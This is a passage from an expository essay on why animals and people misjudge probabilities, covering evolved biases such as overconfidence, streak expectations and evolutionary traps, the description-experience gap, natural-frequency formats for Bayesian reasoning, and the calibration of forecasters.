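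After a red signal, by Bayes' rule, the chance of red is 43%, so someone with no other information should still guess blue if both errors cost the same. In some sessions, however, wrongly guessing blue cost 12 Swiss francs and wrongly guessing red cost 6. This lowers the threshold for guessing red from 50% to 33%, so the same person should follow the signal. Following the signal instead of always guessing blue raises the error rate from 33% to 40%, but lowers the average cost per guess from 4 francs to 3.20. Participants guessed red much more often when the costs were unequal.

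The researchers also tried to trigger a supposed tendency to suspect unseen agents, a bias that might have evolved to deal with ancestral dangers. For some participants, the instructions described the payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments that "we" would hand out, instead of as rises and falls in income. This had no detectable effect on their guesses. A few words on a screen may be too weak to trigger such a bias, so the result does not rule it out. But the experiment does show that people can shift towards the less harmful error in response to present payoffs, without needing an inherited false belief.

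### Overconfidence in contests

In the best-known model of an evolved false belief, from Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), two animals each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the resource. An animal claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival, but it always misjudges the rival's strength by a fixed amount and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it. It may also inherit a mistaken view of its own strength.

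Suppose two stags misjudge each other by 2 points, the resource is worth 3 units, and each stag loses 1 unit if they fight. The table shows a stag's average payoff against a rival that judges its own strength correctly.

| Stag's strength and rival's strength | Stag that knows its own strength | Stag that overrates itself by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 9 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 9 against 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
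| 10 against 7 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 against 10 | 0 | −0.50 |

An accurate stag of strength 10 sees a rival of strength 9 as either an 11 or a 7, so half the time it backs off from an animal it could beat. An overconfident stag of the same strength thinks it is a 12, so it claims the resource either way. But when it meets a rival of strength 13, half the time it mistakes that rival for a weaker one and loses a fight. If strength gaps of less than 2 points are as common as gaps of 2 to 4 points, selection favours overconfidence among accurate rivals when the fitness gained from the resource is more than 1.5 times the fitness lost in a fight.

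Johnson and Fowler find the same threshold for whole populations. Above it, selection leads to animals that all overrate themselves by exactly the size of the error. When the resource is worth less than a third of the fitness lost in a fight, a population of animals that all underrate themselves by that amount is always stable. Between these values, the two types can coexist, and accurate animals can also persist if the errors are small. When errors follow a bell curve, selection favours overconfidence if the ratio of the resource's value to the fitness lost in a fight is above about 0.7, and underconfidence if it is below, so accuracy is best only at that one ratio.

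Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, noticed that an animal could make the winning choices without overestimating its strength. A stag that knew its own strength, but claimed the resource unless its rival seemed at least 2 points stronger, would behave exactly like the overconfident one. Overconfidence helps in the model because the animals cannot change the rule "claim if you seem stronger", just as a false belief helped the mouse that could not lower its threshold. Johnson and Fowler defend the rule as a short cut that takes less calculation than weighing the odds. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, think such explanations are still incomplete, and that a better theory may have to explain how the constraints on decision-making evolved.

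The animals in the model deceive only themselves, since a rival cannot see how confident they are. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let both overconfidence and bluffing evolve. Bluffing tended to reach a higher level but was less resistant to punishment.

It is also uncertain how overconfident people are. Van Veelen and Nowak cite surveys in which most people rate themselves above average, but people who judge their chances accurately could give the same answers. Suppose half of all drivers are skilled and never crash, and 40% of the others have crashed. Then 80% of drivers have never crashed, and each of them has a 62.5% chance of being skilled. So four drivers in five can correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) report that the vast majority of such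 findings are consistent with Bayesian updating. But their own two experiments, which used easy quizzes and a stricter test, found overconfidence that Bayesian updating could not explain.

### Expecting streaks

Basketball fans often believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to make the next shot. Psychologists call this belief the hot-hand fallacy when successive shots are independent. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett argued in 2009 that it comes from an adaptation for finding food. Berries, insects and nuts tend to occur in clumps, so finding one is a good sign that more are nearby.

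Wilke and Barrett had people search for fruit and other resources on a computer and predict after each result whether the next would be a hit or a miss. The sequences were as random as coin tosses, yet people expected streaks in every type of resource, and this expectation was no weaker by the end. Right answers always earned the same amount, so unequal penalties for the two kinds of error cannot explain the result. But McKay and Efferson point out that every strategy does equally well at predicting a fair coin. Someone who knew that the sequence was random could have predicted streaks and earned just as much on average, so the predictions do not prove that people believed in streaks.

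A stronger test uses a setting where expecting streaks leads to wrong guesses. Suppose an animal has to guess which of two sides holds a reward. An animal that always expects repeats will be right 70% of the time if the reward stays on the same side 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time if the reward stays 30% of the time. In the second case, it could reach 70% by always expecting a change. An animal with no expectation either way should learn both patterns equally well.

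In 2014, Tommy Blanchard, Wilke and Benjamin Hayden gave three rhesus monkeys a gambling task in which they varied how strongly successive outcomes were correlated. The monkeys chose better when outcomes tended to repeat than when they tended to alternate, which suggests that the bias is not peculiar to people. However, an animal that simply repeated its last rewarded choice would show the same pattern. The monkeys may therefore have had an inherited expectation of clumps or just a fast learning rule, although clumped food may be one reason why such a rule evolved. Animals can also overcome any such expectation, as the bumblebees did when they learned to leave uniform patches after finding food.

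### Evolutionary traps

An inherited rule can become harmful when the environment changes. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a cue that once led animals to a good option now leads them to prefer a bad one. Mayflies are a well-documented example. They lay their eggs in water, which they recognise by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly horizontally. In 1998, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that mayflies in Hungary were laying eggs in large numbers on dry asphalt roads near streams. Asphalt also polarises reflected light horizontally, and a smooth, dark road can do so more strongly than the stream does.

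For most of the mayflies' history, strongly polarised light from below was an excellent sign of water. If 99% of such surfaces were once water and half are now road, a mayfly that follows the old rule behaves as if its eggs were nearly twice as likely to land in water as they really are. Where the road is more attractive than water, the mayfly also ranks the two surfaces in the wrong order, preferring the one where its eggs are certain to die to the one where they might live. It cannot learn from the mistake, because adult mayflies usually live for no more than a few days and never see what happens to their eggs.

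The consequences of errors can change as well as the frequencies. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have inherited overconfidence from ancestors who stood to lose little in a fight compared with what they could win, and may keep it in wars where the potential losses are large compared with the gains. This is much more speculative than the mayfly case, because nobody can measure how much those ancestors gained from prizes or lost in fights.

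### Complex worlds and simple tests

A laboratory can also be a changed environment. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) argues that animals evolved where conditions vary from place to place and tend to persist for a while. Experiments often remove this structure, so a rule that works well in the wild can look irrational in the laboratory. The starlings' preference for early information may be an example.

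One argument concerns animals that seem too optimistic about predators. Suppose an animal must survive ten days to breed, and predators are equally likely to be common or rare. When they are common, a cautious animal has a 60% chance of surviving each day and a bold one 40%. When they are rare, the cautious animal has a 95% chance, because it finds less food, and the bold one 99%.

| Period to survive | Cautious animal | Bold animal |
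|---|---|---|
| One day | 77.5% | 69.5% |
| Ten days, with predators varying independently from day to day | 8% | 3% |
| Ten days, with predators equally common throughout | 30% | 45% |

If the number of predators stays the same for all ten days, both animals will almost certainly die when predators are common. Their behaviour matters mainly when predators are rare, so selection favours the bold animal. An experimenter who looked at only one day would find boldness sensible only if the chance that predators were common was below 17%. The true chance is 50%, so the bold animal would seem to underestimate the danger even if it knew the odds exactly.

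Persistent conditions could also explain why animals value food according to how hungry they were when they learned about it. Birds, insects and fish have preferred a food source they discovered when hungry over an equally good one they discovered when well fed. Hunger is a sign of hard times, and if the best food differs between good times and bad, an animal benefits most from remembering what worked when a wrong choice could have killed it. In computer simulations, this way of learning evolved when conditions changed slowly and the animals could not observe them directly.

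In the wild, a lack of information about an option may itself be informative. Trimmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Hayden and others in which rhesus monkeys avoided gambles with unknown odds. As two of the monkeys gained experience with these gambles, their aversion faded towards zero. An initial aversion could be reasonable if unfamiliar options are often bad. Trimmer and colleagues give the example of a cave that may be unfamiliar because nobody who went in ever came out.

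Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist could invent a past environment to explain almost any mistake. They say a good explanation must also predict which species will show a bias, and when. For example, they expect some biases to be stronger in animals that eat fruit or nectar, which come in short-lived clumps, than in grazers, whose food is widespread and steady. They also suggest letting fruit flies or nematodes evolve under different patterns of environmental change to see whether the predicted biases appear.

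## Why do people misjudge stated probabilities, and what does formal calibration add?

A starling has to peck a key to find out that it gives food 20% of the time. People learn many odds in the same way, but they are also told odds in words and numbers, as when a forecast gives a 10% chance of rain or a leaflet lists the side effects of a drug. They often handle stated odds badly, though learning from experience also has weaknesses.

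### Following a hidden probability

*The Perception of Probability* (2014) reports an experiment by Randy Gallistel, who had argued that mice calculate with probabilities, and his colleagues on how well people track a changing probability. Ten people watched a computer draw red and green rings from a hidden box, one at a time, and used a slider to show their current estimate of the mix. The true mix changed without warning, once every 200 draws on average, and each person saw about 10,000 draws.

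The median estimate was close to the true probability, whatever that was. People did not generally overestimate small chances or underestimate large ones, and they usually noticed big changes quickly. They left the slider alone for many draws and then moved it in one step, whereas under the error-correction rule they would have moved it a little after every ring. Sometimes they decided later that a change they had reported had not happened. Gallistel and colleagues think that people divide the sequence into stretches with constant odds and remember where the odds changed.

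Individual estimates were less accurate than the median, but part of this error is unavoidable. An observer who counted perfectly and knew when the odds had changed to 50–50 would still have a standard error of about 11 percentage points twenty draws later. The experiment is better evidence than most animal experiments that subjects can estimate a probability accurately, because people reported their estimates directly and researchers did not have to infer them from choices that also depend on payoffs.

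### Gambles that people read about or sample

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning odds. In the study, 100 students in Haifa chose between simple gambles. Half read the amounts and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money. The table shows the four problems in which one option was certain.

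| Gamble | Sure alternative | Rare outcome of the gamble | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 points | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

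In every row, the rare outcome had more influence on the students who had read about it. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people who read about gambles choose as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. Hertwig and colleagues found that people who instead learned about gambles by sampling the outcomes chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. The researchers called for a separate theory of decisions based on sampling.

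They suggest that the gap could explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccination. A parent can read that a vaccine causes a high fever in up to 1 in 1,000 children and a seizure in about 1 in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 500 children has a 61% chance of never having seen the fever, if it affects exactly 1 in 1,000, and a 96% chance of never having seen a seizure.

### How much of the gap comes from small samples?

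The students who sampled pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32 points has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32. In the experiment, 18 of 25 students never saw it, so as far as they knew, they were choosing between three points and nothing.

Hertwig and colleagues explain that small samples tend to underrepresent rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from that gamble, about 392 will see the 32 less often than its probability implies, 285 exactly as often and 323 more often. Their estimates will still average out to the true probability, because those who see the 32 too often are further off, on average, than those who see it too rarely. But each person acts on their own sample.

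That imbalance is too small to explain the experiment's result. With seven draws it reverses, because 52% of people will see the 32 at least once, and one in seven is more than 10%. If every student had drawn seven times from each gamble, about 59% of them should have seen the rare outcome less often than expected, averaged over the six problems, but 78% did. The students may have been unlucky, or they may have tended to stop while a button's results still looked consistent. Either way, the experiment probably exaggerated the usual gap.

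Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, attribute the gap almost entirely to what the students happened to see. When they reanalysed the data using the frequencies in each student's own sample, prospect theory fitted most choices made after sampling about as well as it fitted choices made after reading. In a repeat with 46 students, estimates of the chances correlated at 0.97 with the frequencies the students had seen. Prospect theory predicted 63% of their choices from these estimates, but only 40% from the true probabilities.

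This shows that people can estimate sampled frequencies well, but it is weaker support for prospect theory. Guessing would predict half the choices correctly, and some of the others became trivial to predict. Almost any theory predicts that a person who has seen one button give only zeros will choose the one that gives three points.

Much larger data sets suggest that sampling is the main cause but not the only one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and close to zero when both options were gambles. People who sampled freely missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of the problems.

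Several experiments had reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times or by matching the samples to the true odds. Gaps of between 3.5 and 26.1 points remained, with a weighted average of 14.8. Wulff and colleagues also selected cases in which people had seen nearly the right frequencies, by chance or design. A gap in the usual direction remained in five of the six problems with enough data. The studies used different gambles and methods, so subtracting 14.8 from 20 doesn't show that small samples cause a quarter of the gap.

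Part of the remainder may come from memory, if people give recent outcomes more weight. People may also base their choices on a different probability from the one they report. According to *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation*, people who learned from experience overestimated the chance of rare events when asked, yet chose as if those events were less likely than they really were. Paying them for accurate estimates reduced the discrepancy. A researcher who inferred a person's estimate from their choices could therefore mistake an overestimate for an underestimate.

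### A medical test in percentages and in counts

People make larger errors when they have to combine several stated probabilities. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses an example about breast cancer screening. A woman in a certain age group has a 1% chance of having the disease. The chance of a positive test is 80% if she has it and 9.6% if she doesn't. What is the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer?

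By Bayes' rule, the answer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or 7.8%.

In an earlier study by David Eddy, 95 of 100 doctors put the chance of cancer given a positive test between 70% and 80%. They seem to have confused this with the chance of a positive test given cancer.

The same information is much easier to use as counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* sets out these counts in a table.

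| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The top row shows the women who test positive, and 8 of those 103 have cancer. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. The 8 women with cancer and the 95 without it already reflect how rare the disease is, so nobody has to multiply by its prevalence.

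Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind. They classed an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students gave Bayesian answers 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. With short versions, which gave only the equivalents of 8 and 103, the figures rose to 28% and 50%.

In a second study, 15 students did no better with percentages of a group, such as "1% of women have breast cancer", than with probabilities for a single case. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted this, because working with percentages of a group still requires the longer formula.

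They compare natural frequencies with the experience of an old doctor in a society without writing. If 103 of her patients have had a certain symptom and 8 of those had the disease, she can estimate that the next patient with the symptom has about an 8% chance of having the disease, without knowing how common it is. A foraging animal can do the same by tracking how often food has followed a cue. But such a tally becomes misleading if the disease becomes more common. If it becomes five times as common, 40 of every 1,000 people will have both the disease and the symptom, and 91 will have the symptom alone. The chance that a patient with the symptom has the disease rises to about 31%, but the doctor's old tally still gives 8%. Someone who had kept separate figures for how common the disease is and how often the symptom occurs with and without it could work out the new chance at once.

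### An evolved format or just a clearer one?

In *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, Cosmides and Tooby (1996) offer an evolutionary explanation for why people reason better with counts than with percentages. A hunter can't observe a 25% chance of success in the north canyon, because today's hunt will either succeed or fail. But the hunter can remember that 5 of the last 20 hunts there succeeded. Selection could therefore have adapted minds to take in frequencies but not percentages, which our ancestors never encountered.

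Cosmides and Tooby tested this with another notorious problem, in which a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test wrongly gives 5% of healthy people a positive result. If the test detects every real case, someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. When other researchers put the problem to 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School in the 1970s, only 11 gave this answer. When Cosmides and Tooby restated it in counts, 76% of their participants got it right. The figure rose to 92% when participants also marked the sick people and the positive tests on a diagram of 100 squares.

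The argument explains why percentages might be hard, but it does not show that people have an evolved mechanism for written counts. Like a percentage, "8 out of every 10 women" is a description in symbols, whereas a hunter would have met the cases one at a time. The diagram had the greatest effect, but marking squares is at least as different from remembering hunts as reading is.

The main rival explanation is that counts help because they reveal nested sets. The 8 women with cancer and a positive test are visibly part of the 103 with a positive test, so it is easy to see that 8 should be divided by 103. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer contrast the two accounts in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*. In the evolutionary account, people process natural frequencies easily and automatically, whereas in the nested-sets account they have to reason about the sets deliberately, and the format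 makes this easier.

In 2001 Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tried to separate the accounts by giving people problems about one person's chances. For example, the person had 4 chances in 100 of being infected, and 3 of those 4 chances were associated with a positive test. People did about as well as with counts of patients, even though the problem concerned only one person. Supporters of the evolutionary account replied that whole numbers of chances are natural frequencies, just worded differently. That reply is fair, but it makes the accounts hard to tell apart, because almost any wording that reveals the sets also contains whole numbers.

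Differences between people are more informative. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped students who were good with numbers. If everyone had inherited an automatic ability to use natural frequencies, the other students should have benefited too. The result fits better with the idea that people reason deliberately about sets, although the less numerate students might have done well if they had seen the cases one by one.

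The benefit is also smaller than the early experiments suggested. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that people solved 24% of Bayesian reasoning problems when the problems used natural frequencies (counts), and 4% when they used probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people given natural frequencies converted them to percentages before trying to solve the problem.

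### Pigeons and students play Monty Hall

In 2010, Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder compared people with pigeons on a famous puzzle about probability. A prize lies behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has nothing behind it. The player can then stay with the first door or switch to the remaining one. The first pick is right a third of the time, so staying wins a third of the time and switching wins the other two thirds. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize, and stay.

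In the pigeons' version, three lit keys replaced the doors and grain was the prize. Six pigeons switched in about 36% of trials on the first day and about 96% after a month of daily sessions. Twelve students who played 200 rounds switched 57% of the time at first and only 66% at the end. At those final rates, a pigeon would win 65% of its games and a student 55%.

The pigeons had far more practice than the students, so the comparison is biased in their favour. On their first day, the pigeons did worse than the students. The students' final rate of switching was close to two thirds, the share of games that switching wins, so they may have been matching probabilities, or they may just have been learning slowly.

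If a pigeon keeps one value for switching and one for staying, and adjusts them by the error-correction rule, it will come to prefer switching without having to understand the Monty Hall problem. When Herbranson and Schroeder made staying the better choice, the pigeons adjusted to that too. But a student who has reasoned that two closed doors must mean even odds can attribute each loss to bad luck.

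### Judging chances without schooling

Despite the failures with percentages, people don't seem to need schooling to think about chance. Laura Fontanari and colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Cognition in Two Indigenous Mayan Groups* (2014) with Kaqchikel and K'iche' adults in remote parts of Guatemala who had never been to school and could not read or write. The adults bet on the colour of tokens drawn at random, and some problems gave them extra information about the draw. They did about as well as Mayan schoolchildren and Western adults.

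Suppose a bag holds four round red tokens, one square red token and three square green ones. Red is the better bet, because five of the eight tokens are red. If the person drawing feels that the token is square, green becomes the better bet, because three of the four square tokens are green. The reasoning is the same as in the medical problem, but here it only requires comparing small groups.

These bets show that people without schooling can rank chances correctly and revise the ranking when they learn more. As with the apes and their buckets, the bets don't show how precisely people judge each chance. People could evidently tell which of two outcomes was more likely without the methods for calculating chances that were developed in the seventeenth century.

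### Forecasters who find out and experts who don't

People can also learn to state accurate probabilities. Brier's early forecasters were badly calibrated, and rain followed only half of their forecasts of 80% or more. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler later examined about 25,000 rain forecasts that meteorologists in Chicago made in the four years to 1976, and found that the stated probabilities were very close to the actual frequencies.

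Doctors did much worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. The doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with coughs, who then had chest X-rays. When the doctors put the chance at almost 90%, only about 20% of the patients had pneumonia. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. About 15% of the events the experts considered impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they considered certain did not.

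Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. A doctor may never learn what was wrong with a patient who went home and recovered, and a political expert may wait years for an outcome that people then interpret differently. But feedback is not the only difference between these groups. Forecasters also have computer models, and tomorrow's rain may be easier to predict than a revolution. A doctor afraid of missing pneumonia may also state a high probability to justify an X-ray.

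A 1980 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff better isolates the effect of feedback. People answered general-knowledge questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. After every 200 answers, they received a detailed report on their calibration. Those who had started out badly calibrated improved, nearly all of them after the first report, but the improvement carried over only partly to other tasks.

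*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues that are reliably linked to particular outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. The outcomes can still be uncertain. A poker player can't know the next card but can judge the odds from the visible cards. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is not good evidence that these conditions hold.

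The same conditions distinguish many of animals' successes from their failures. Lima's woodpeckers searched dozens of similar logs and found out at once whether each hole held food. Mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt never see the result. Natural selection can make up for missing feedback, but only if the danger also killed the animals' ancestors.

### What formal calibration adds

A pigeon in the Monty Hall task could learn its odds only by playing, but a formal probability can apply to an event that has never happened. For example, if a rocket that has never launched has three stages, each similar to stages that have worked 98% of the time, and the stages fail independently, the chance that all three will work is about 94%.

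Some statisticians object that a single event has no probability, because it either happens or it doesn't. Cosmides and Tooby explain that on this view a probability is a frequency within a group of similar events. Calibration offers a practical answer to this objection by grouping a forecaster's predictions by their stated probability. A researcher can't tell from one election whether a forecast of 70% was right, but can collect every event to which the same forecaster gave 70%, on any subject, and count how many happened.

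Scoring also reveals errors that can go unnoticed when decisions turn out well. Mice that overestimate the danger of a predator and undervalue their own lives may still flee at the right times because the two errors cancel out, so neither can be detected from their survival. If a forecaster gives 80% to events that happen half the time, the error will be visible in the records even if nobody has lost anything by it yet.

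Stating a probability also separates how likely someone thinks an event is from what is at stake, whereas an animal's behaviour combines the two. When a mouse flees, an observer who knows how much fleeing and being caught would each harm it can conclude only that the chance of a predator seemed to the mouse to be above 5%. Cosmides and Tooby describe a doctor who treats every woman with a positive test while believing that 20% of them are healthy, because leaving a cancer untreated would do more harm than treating a healthy woman. If the doctor also tells patients that the chance of cancer is 80%, a woman for whom the treatment is unusually dangerous can decide whether that is high enough for her to accept it.

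People can also pass such numbers on and combine them by calculation, which they can't do with a word like "worrying". Suppose a woman with a positive mammogram takes a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. Each positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.80/0.096, or 8.3, so a second one raises the chance from 7.8% to 41%.

Even a simple average of opinions can help. If one forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and another gives it 90%, their average is 75%. If it rains, the two forecasters have a mean Brier score of 0.085 (lower is better), and the average forecast scores 0.0625. If it stays dry, the figures are 0.585 and 0.5625. The average forecast scores better than the forecasters' mean in both cases, although one of the forecasters may still beat it.

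### What it cannot supply

To do better than quoting the base rate of rain every day, a forecaster needs cues that distinguish wet days from dry ones, and calibration can't provide them.

Calibration also doesn't determine which group's frequency to use for an event. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a healthy woman of 49 whose mother had breast cancer. In their invented figures, the disease affects 4% of women between 35 and 50, 11% of women between 45 and 90, and 22% of women in the older group whose mothers had it. A forecaster who used any one of these figures for everyone in the corresponding group would be calibrated. Narrower groups are usually better at separating women who get the disease from those who don't, but they contain fewer people, and the narrowest contains only the woman herself, so their frequencies are less reliable.

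The same problem affects the prior in Bayes' rule. In another of their examples, two readers give a hypothesis probabilities of 20% and 60% before seeing an experiment whose result is 70% likely if the hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false. After seeing the result, the first reader should be 37% confident in the hypothesis and the second 78%, though both have used the rule correctly. If four more independent experiments supported the hypothesis equally strongly, the figures would be 95% and 99%. Enough evidence can make the prior nearly irrelevant, but people often need a probability most when evidence is scarce.

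Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 separate disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. That record would not be surprising even if the true chance were 3%, because all 100 would still fail to happen about 5% of the time. A researcher would need several hundred cases to tell 1% from 3% with any confidence, and for the largest disasters there may never be that many. The forecaster then has to assume, like an animal with an inherited fear, that new dangers will resemble past ones.
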